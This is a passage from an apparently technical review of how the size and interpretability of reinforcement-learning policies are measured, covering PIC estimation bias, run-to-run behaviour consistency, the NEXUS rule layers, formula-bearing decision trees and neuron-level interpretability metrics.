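| Two links, 1.65 m in all | 4.200 | 0.046 | 0.725 | 0.946 |

With dense rewards, PIC ranked the two-link arm as the easiest and the short one-link arm as the hardest. When Nkhumise and colleagues trained SAC on the same tasks, the order of difficulty was reversed. POIC rated the two-link arm as easier with sparse rewards than with dense ones, but SAC learned the dense version and couldn't solve the sparse one without an additional technique. Both measures ranked the three arms correctly when the rewards were sparse.

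Nkhumise and colleagues suggest that random weights almost never produce a good policy, so the measures mostly compare bad ones, and that neither measure accounts for learning. The way they estimated PIC may be another cause. They sorted the returns into 100,000 bins but ran each random network for only 500 episodes. Suppose the weights had no effect on the returns, and the returns were spread evenly over the bins. One network's 500 returns would nearly all land in different bins, giving an entropy of about $\ln 500 \approx 6.2$, while the returns of all 10,000 networks together would give about $\ln 100{,}000 \approx 11.5$. PIC is estimated as the difference, so it would come out at about 5.3 when its true value was zero.

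This error could account for much of the values measured with dense rewards, which were only between 4.0 and 4.2. With sparse rewards, a 50-step episode has only 51 possible returns, so 500 episodes give a much better estimate, and PIC ranked the arms correctly there. POIC doesn't use bins, so its mistakes must have another cause. For now, dividing a policy's variability by PIC or POIC would probably add errors to a comparison between tasks.

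### The same network trained several times

The random numbers used in training also affect a policy's behaviour, along with its structure and task. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same kind of network with the same algorithm on the same cheetah task and changed only the random numbers. From the same starting position, one policy began with a small hop, another walked at first, and a third made a medium-sized hop followed by a larger jump. The three policies would score the same on every static measure of size.

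They measure this kind of variation by comparing the action probabilities of two policies in the same state:

$$\mathcal V=\mathbb E_{i,j}\,\mathbb E_{s}\Big[D\big(\pi^{(i)}(\cdot\mid s),\,\pi^{(j)}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big].$$

The policies $\pi^{(i)}$ and $\pi^{(j)}$ come from separate training runs, and $D$ measures how far apart their action probabilities are. The states are those the algorithm's policies tend to visit. A low value means training gives similar behaviour each time. Unlike the reliability metrics of Chan and colleagues, this measure can distinguish a hopping cheetah from a walking one that earns the same return.

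Hussing and colleagues make runs more alike by adding randomness to the policies. A higher temperature in maximum-entropy training weakens the influence of a policy's return estimates, so two runs with different estimates have more similar action probabilities. If the two runs' estimates in a state differ by at most $\Delta$, and both use a temperature of at least $\Delta/\kappa$, then the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their action probabilities is at most $2\kappa$. For example, if the estimates differ by at most 3 and the temperature is 6, then $\kappa$ is 0.5 and the divergence is at most 1.

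Because a single run has no access to the estimates from other runs, the practical method, Q-value expectile disagreement (QED), trains two value networks side by side within one run and raises the temperature in states where their estimates differ. As the difference shrinks, the temperature falls and the policy becomes more deterministic.

On 18 simulated control tasks, with ten training runs each, QED reduced the divergence between runs about a hundredfold. With a well-chosen setting, it did this without lowering the return. Pushing the divergence as low as possible lowered the return by about 5% with one base algorithm, MAD-SAC, and by over 10% with a version of SAC. The return also varied up to 50% less between runs with MAD-SAC, but not with SAC, where some runs became unstable and failed to learn.

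Two policies can have a low divergence just because both act almost at random. Hussing and colleagues therefore measured the distance between the policies' actions during runs of 100 steps, and found that this distance fell too. All the cheetahs they show begin with the same wide jump after training with QED. Nothing in the method makes the actions within an episode more regular, so a set of policies could behave very similarly and still all chatter. On tasks with many joints, the divergence often stayed above 1, a level they consider important for keeping behaviour similar over many steps.

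### Which comparisons are fair

The three ordinary cheetahs had the same structure but still behaved differently. A fair comparison therefore needs several training runs of each structure, and the difference between structures must be large relative to the spread among runs of the same structure.

The policies should also perform the same task with the same starting states, inputs and noise, and earn similar returns. If one policy outputs continuous forces and another picks from a short list, both sets of actions need rounding to the same steps before computing their entropy or compressing them. Comparing absolute values between tasks is rarely justified. It is safer to count the tasks on which the small policy is steadier than the large one.

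Another option is to give both policies the same recorded states and compare their actions. This prevents the task from affecting which states each policy is tested on, but it can miss important behaviour. The distilled pole-balancing tree closely matched its network on recorded states. It chattered only when it controlled the cart itself, because each push then determined the next state it had to respond to.

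## Complexity that the measures do not count

The number of tests in the pole-balancing tree that chattered does not include the arithmetic needed to compute the extra feature it was given. That arithmetic is tiny, but in other policies most of the computation happens in parts not included in the published size.

### Neural skills behind a short list of rules

*Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* presents NEXUS, a method that splits a policy into two layers. At every step a short program chooses a skill, and a neural network trained for that skill chooses the action. In the Atari game Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots enemies and rescues divers. The program for it is easy to read:

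1. If oxygen is low or all the divers are on board, surface.
2. Otherwise, if an enemy is close, fight.
3. Otherwise, if a diver is available, rescue it.
4. Otherwise, fight.

The paper counts 4 rules and 4 conditions, with an average path of 3 tests. By the same count, NUDGE, an earlier method whose rules choose the actions directly, has 16 rules and 46 conditions, with an average path of 23.56 tests. One NUDGE rule makes the submarine fire left if it faces left and a visible enemy is to its left at the same depth.

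Both averages weight every path equally, whereas average decision path length normally weights each path by how often the policy uses it. Weighting by use could change NUDGE's average a lot. A reader who checks its rules from the top reaches the two firing rules after 6 and 10 conditions, so if the submarine spent all its time firing, the average would be about 8.

A second version of NEXUS has only 2 rules and a reported average of 2.5 tests, but this count leaves out the neural network that picks a skill when the rules allow several. The 2.5 average depends on oxygen being low half the time, yet the paper reports that the surfacing skill ran in 7% of steps, which was 70% of the steps in which the rules allowed it. The rules therefore allowed it in only 10% of steps, and the average path must be at least 2.9 tests. Similar figures for the rescue skill imply that a diver was available in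 about two-thirds of steps. Fighting is always allowed, so the network made the final choice in at least two-thirds of steps.

The count also leaves out the skills. If the published settings mean three hidden layers of 64 units, the connections between those layers alone have 8,320 parameters per skill, or about 25,000 for the three skills. A condition such as "an enemy is close" counts as one test, even though evaluating it means measuring distances and comparing them with a threshold that someone chose.

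The paper acknowledges that its measures cover only the rules. It claims to explain why the agent selects a skill and what that skill is trained to achieve, not how the skill achieves it. The reward function for each skill is also readable code. This is enough for many purposes. For example, an operator who asks why the submarine is heading upwards can get a complete answer from the first rule.

The readable layer also affects what the agent does. When the researchers removed all the enemies from Seaquest, the version with the four rules raised its score from 2,229 to 9,417. The score of a version with neural skills and a learned network in place of the rules fell from 2,101 to zero. On Kangaroo, another Atari game, the rules helped less, and the score fell from 1,030 to 449.

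An operator can't tell from the rules whether the submarine will hit a shark on its way up. A reward function describes what the designers wanted from a skill, but the trained network may do something else. The comparison with NUDGE also needs care because NUDGE scored only 47 on the ordinary game. NEXUS's much higher score probably comes largely from the networks that the count leaves out.

### Formulas inside the nodes

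A decision tree can also look small because each node does more work. Mansour and colleagues measure their maze policies by depth, but they allow each test to use a weighted sum of the agent's coordinates, as in an oblique tree. In two dimensions, the tree needs these sums to choose which corner of the agent's rectangle to head for. Suppose the rectangle runs from $v_1$ to $v_2$ horizontally and from $h_1$ to $h_2$ vertically, and the remaining distances to the goal are $V_1$ from the lower-left corner and $V_2$ from the upper-right one. For an agent at $(x,y)$, the lower-left corner is at least as good when

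$$(x-v_1)+(y-h_1)+V_1 \le (v_2-x)+(h_2-y)+V_2,$$

which simplifies to

$$x+y \le \tfrac12\,(v_1+v_2+h_1+h_2+V_2-V_1).$$

The test $x+y\le 99$ takes only one addition and one comparison, but a tree that tests one coordinate at a time needs many more nodes to do the same job. On a grid of 100×100 cells numbered from 0, the test's boundary is diagonal. A tree with single-coordinate tests needs at least 199 leaves to reproduce it, because each of the 100 cells on the diagonal and the 99 just beyond it needs its own leaf.

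The constants also contain complexity. Before anyone builds the tree, a shortest-path algorithm computes the distance to the goal from every corner, and with 100 obstacles there can be 40,401 corners. A reader can carry out the test above and still not be able to tell from the tree why that route is the shortest.

Mansour and colleagues are mainly interested in two or three dimensions, where the sums stay short. In ten dimensions, choosing a corner could take 1,023 comparisons, each involving a sum of up to ten coordinates. Their bound on depth grows with the number of comparisons but does not depend on the length of each sum.

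*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (Paleja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes Interpretable Continuous Control Trees, which test one feature at a time and have a linear formula for each control in every leaf. In one tree for Lunar Lander, a path with three tests ends in a leaf that sets the main engine to 2.1 times the craft's angle plus 0.2, and the side engines to 9.8 times the angle minus 0.5. That decision takes seven operations: three comparisons, two multiplications, one addition and one subtraction.

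The next table applies the same count to all their Lunar Lander trees. It assumes balanced trees and one constant per formula.

| Features in each leaf formula | Leaves | Depth | Operations per decision | Operations in the whole tree | Return (200 solves the task) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fixed actions) | 32 | 5 | 5 | 31 | 192.4 |
| 1 | 8 | 3 | 7 | 39 | 190.1 |
| 2 | 8 | 3 | 11 | 71 | 258.4 |
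| 3 | 8 | 3 | 15 | 103 | 275.8 |
| All 8 | 8 | 3 | 35 | 263 | 300.5 |

The four trees with formulas have the same depth and number of leaves, but the largest does five times as much arithmetic per decision as the smallest. Replacing fixed actions with one-feature formulas cuts the leaves from 32 to 8 at almost the same return, but raises the number of operations in the whole tree from 31 to 39. The 8-leaf tree is still easier to read in full, because it contains 39 numbers instead of 95.

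Paleja and colleagues argue that engineers widely use linear controllers and generally consider them interpretable. They accept that a formula with very many features would not be interpretable, so they limit the features per leaf and report the number of parameters as well as leaves. The policy is also easy to verify because each test uses only one feature. Each leaf therefore covers a box of states, and a linear formula reaches its highest value at a corner of the box, so a program can quickly find the largest possible output.

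They also asked 34 people to work out the outputs of a tree, a written description of the tree and a neural network. People were more accurate and much faster with the tree or the description. The study didn't include a tree with fixed actions, so it doesn't show how much harder the formulas made the task.

In a simulated motorway task, two of the trees had four leaves each, but the one with single-feature formulas made 30 unsafe lane changes in ten episodes, while the one with two-feature formulas made none. Leaf count does not reflect this difference in the formulas, which affected safety.

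### Inputs that someone has already prepared

Someone has to build the system that supplies Atari-playing trees with their lists of objects, and the tree's size doesn't include it.

*Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* prints the Pong tree from Delfosse and colleagues' work. More than half of its roughly 30 tests use a difference between two quantities, such as the height of the player's paddle minus the height of the ball. Each difference counts as one feature, so these look like ordinary single-feature tests, but they are linear tests on the original positions, with weights of 1 and −1. People chose which differences to make available, so they did some of the work of solving the game before training.

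NEXUS receives object data directly from the game, but in a real application it would need a vision system, which could make mistakes. To imitate these mistakes, the researchers made the agents miss 10% of detections and keep the previous position, and added random errors of about 3 pixels. On Seaquest, every method performed much worse when the noise appeared only in testing, though the versions with rules still rescued a relatively large number of divers. Agents that had also trained with noise performed only slightly worse. On Kangaroo, noise in testing raised the scores.

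The rules were the same with and without noise, so no one could have predicted any of these changes from the rule count. A real detector may also cause problems that this test does not cover. For example, it might fail whenever two objects overlap, and then keeping the previous position would not help for long.

There is still a good argument for leaving the detector out of the count. People understand "the ball is above the paddle" more easily than a rule about thousands of pixels, and they can check the detector separately by comparing its output with the screen. If two policies use the same detector, leaving it out doesn't affect which one looks smaller. This was true of the NEXUS experiments, because the neural networks used for comparison also received object data. Comparing an object-based tree with a network that learns from pixels is less fair, because the network's size includes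 the parts that process the image.

### Networks with the same number of neurons

Two networks of equal size can distribute information across their neurons differently. One might have a single neuron that responds only when a robot is about to trip, while the other might spread the same information across ten neurons that also respond to other things. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2023) tried to measure this difference in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*.

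The method fits a small decision tree to each neuron to predict the neuron's output from the robot's state. Each path through the tree gives a list of conditions, such as "the pendulum is hanging to the right and swinging clockwise", and the method treats each list as a possible behaviour. It then calculates three measures.

**Neuron-response variance** measures how much a neuron's output varies while the robot stays on one path, averaged over all paths and neurons. Lower values are better.

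The **mutual information gap** shows whether one neuron stands out as the indicator of each behaviour:

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{H[P_k]}\Big(I[z^{*};P_k]-\max_{j}\tilde I[z^{j};P_k]\Big).$$

$P_k$ is one of the $K$ paths and $H[P_k]$ is its entropy. $I[z^{*};P_k]$ is the information, in bits, that the most informative neuron carries about the path, and the maximum is over the other neurons. The tilde in $\tilde I$ means that the calculation first removes information that comes only from overlap between paths. If a path has an entropy of 1 bit and the two most informative neurons carry 0.8 and 0.3 bits about it, the gap is 0.5, and it would be zero if both carried 0.8 bits.

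**Modularity** shows whether each neuron specialises in one behaviour. For neuron $i$, whose best-matching path is $k^*$, it is

$$1-\frac{\sum_{k\ne k^*}\tilde I[z^i;P_k]^2}{(K-1)\,I[z^i;P_{k^*}]^2}.$$

A neuron that reveals 0.8 bits about one path and nothing about the others scores 1. If there are three paths, a neuron that reveals 0.8, 0.4 and 0 bits about them scores 0.875.

Wang and colleagues compared six types of network on a pendulum, a simulated cheetah and a driving task. They matched the networks by number of neurons, not parameters, and studied a layer of 4 neurons for the pendulum, 10 for the cheetah and 8 for driving. The LSTM effectively had twice as many. The table gives the mutual information gap (higher is better).

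| Network | Pendulum | Cheetah | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| GRU (with memory) | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| LSTM (with memory) | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| ODE-RNN (continuous-time) | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| CfC (continuous-time) | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Neural circuit policy | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.39 |

Neural circuit policies, which have few connections between neurons, came first on all three tasks. On the cheetah, one of their neurons followed the phases of the gait, and another peaked when the robot was about to trip or flip forwards. An engineer could monitor the second neuron for signs of failure. This is the best argument for examining single neurons, and counting neurons would not have revealed what that neuron does.

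Wang and colleagues say that neural circuit policies have few connections but "added complexity" in their neurons and synapses. Each neuron's state follows a differential equation in which the inputs also change how quickly the neuron responds. Comparing networks with the same number of neurons therefore favours those whose neurons each compute more. The driving networks also turn a camera image of 192,000 numbers into 1,280 features before passing them to the eight neurons, and none of the measures count that step.

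Wang and colleagues conclude that networks with cleaner neurons are more interpretable for humans, but they didn't test any people. They relied on Lage and colleagues' earlier finding that longer rules and new concepts slow readers down, and checked whether networks with a larger mutual information gap also had shorter rules. On the driving task, the rank correlations were between 0.66 and 0.77, but they came from only six networks, one of which drove only 42% of the route without crashing. Two unrelated rankings of six items would correlate that strongly 5% to 9% of the time. The information gap and the rule lengths also come from the same fitted trees, so they aren't independent.

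The extracted rules can also be wrong, which limits the usefulness of a neuron's simple description. When Wang and colleagues inferred the conditions from a neuron's output, the pendulum's true state satisfied only 24% to 47% of them, depending on the network. On the other two tasks, the true state satisfied 48% to 62%.

### Why optimising a count moves complexity out of it

Suppose a training method maximises return minus a penalty of 1 for each test. On Lunar Lander, the tree with fixed actions would score 192.4 − 31 = 161.4, and the tree with one-feature formulas would score 190.1 − 7 = 183.1. The method would choose the second tree, although it has more operations and a slightly lower return. If the penalty applied to every operation instead, the first tree would still score 161.4, the second would score 190.1 − 39 = 151.1, and the method would choose the first.

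A policy's score rises when a calculation moves from a part that carries a penalty to one that doesn't, as long as the return stays about the same. In the extreme case, a NEXUS-style policy could have one rule, "always use skill 1", where skill 1 is a network that plays the whole game. This policy would have no conditions and an average path length of zero. Any policy with two actions could become a tree with one test if an engineer supplied a feature that already gave the right action.

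Moving complexity from a tree's structure into its formulas can make the whole policy smaller when the formulas suit the task, as they did in pole balancing. On that task, Paleja and colleagues' trees shrank from 32 leaves to 2 as the number of features in each formula rose from zero to three. The number of operations in the whole tree fell from 31 to 13, while the number per decision rose only from 5 to 7.

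Paleja and colleagues also tried penalizing the size of the weights in the leaf formulas to remove unnecessary features. The penalty made many weights small but not exactly zero, so every term stayed in the formulas and the tree was no shorter to read. In a traffic task with several lanes, the penalized tree kept all 2,189 parameters, compared with 205 for a tree limited to two features per formula.

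None of these studies penalised one part of a policy and measured how much the other parts grew, so nobody has measured how strong the effect is in practice. In NEXUS, people rather than a training algorithm decided where the rules end and the skills begin. But choosing between designs by their published sizes can also favour those that put complexity in the parts that are not counted, just as training with a size penalty can.

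### What to report about a policy's size

A complete report would give the size of each part between the sensors and the motors. The table gives an example for the four-rule version of NEXUS.

| Part | What to report | NEXUS on Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The system that produces them, its size and its error rate | Object data from the game; a separate test with 10% missed detections |
| Conditions | The code behind each name, and who chose the thresholds | 4 conditions; people adjusted the thresholds |
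| Rules | Their number, and the average path over the states the policy visits | 4 rules; an average of 3 tests with all paths weighted equally |
| Skills or leaf formulas | The size of everything the rules call | 3 networks, with three layers of 64 units each |
| Performance | The return of the complete policy, with and without errors in its inputs | 2,229 without errors; lower with them |

*Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* supplies most of this information, but its main comparison with NUDGE uses only the conditions and rules. A comparison can leave out a part that both policies share, such as a detector, as long as the report names it. The report should also state which questions a reader can answer from the readable part, because someone who wants to know the agent's current goal needs to understand less of the policy than someone who wants to predict its next move.

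Unfolding the complete policy into plain code, as Kohler and colleagues do, would include the skills, formulas and feature calculations in one total. That total would still leave out the work of producing the constants. The maze tree would still take little computation to run, because the shortest-path algorithm ran before the measurement began.
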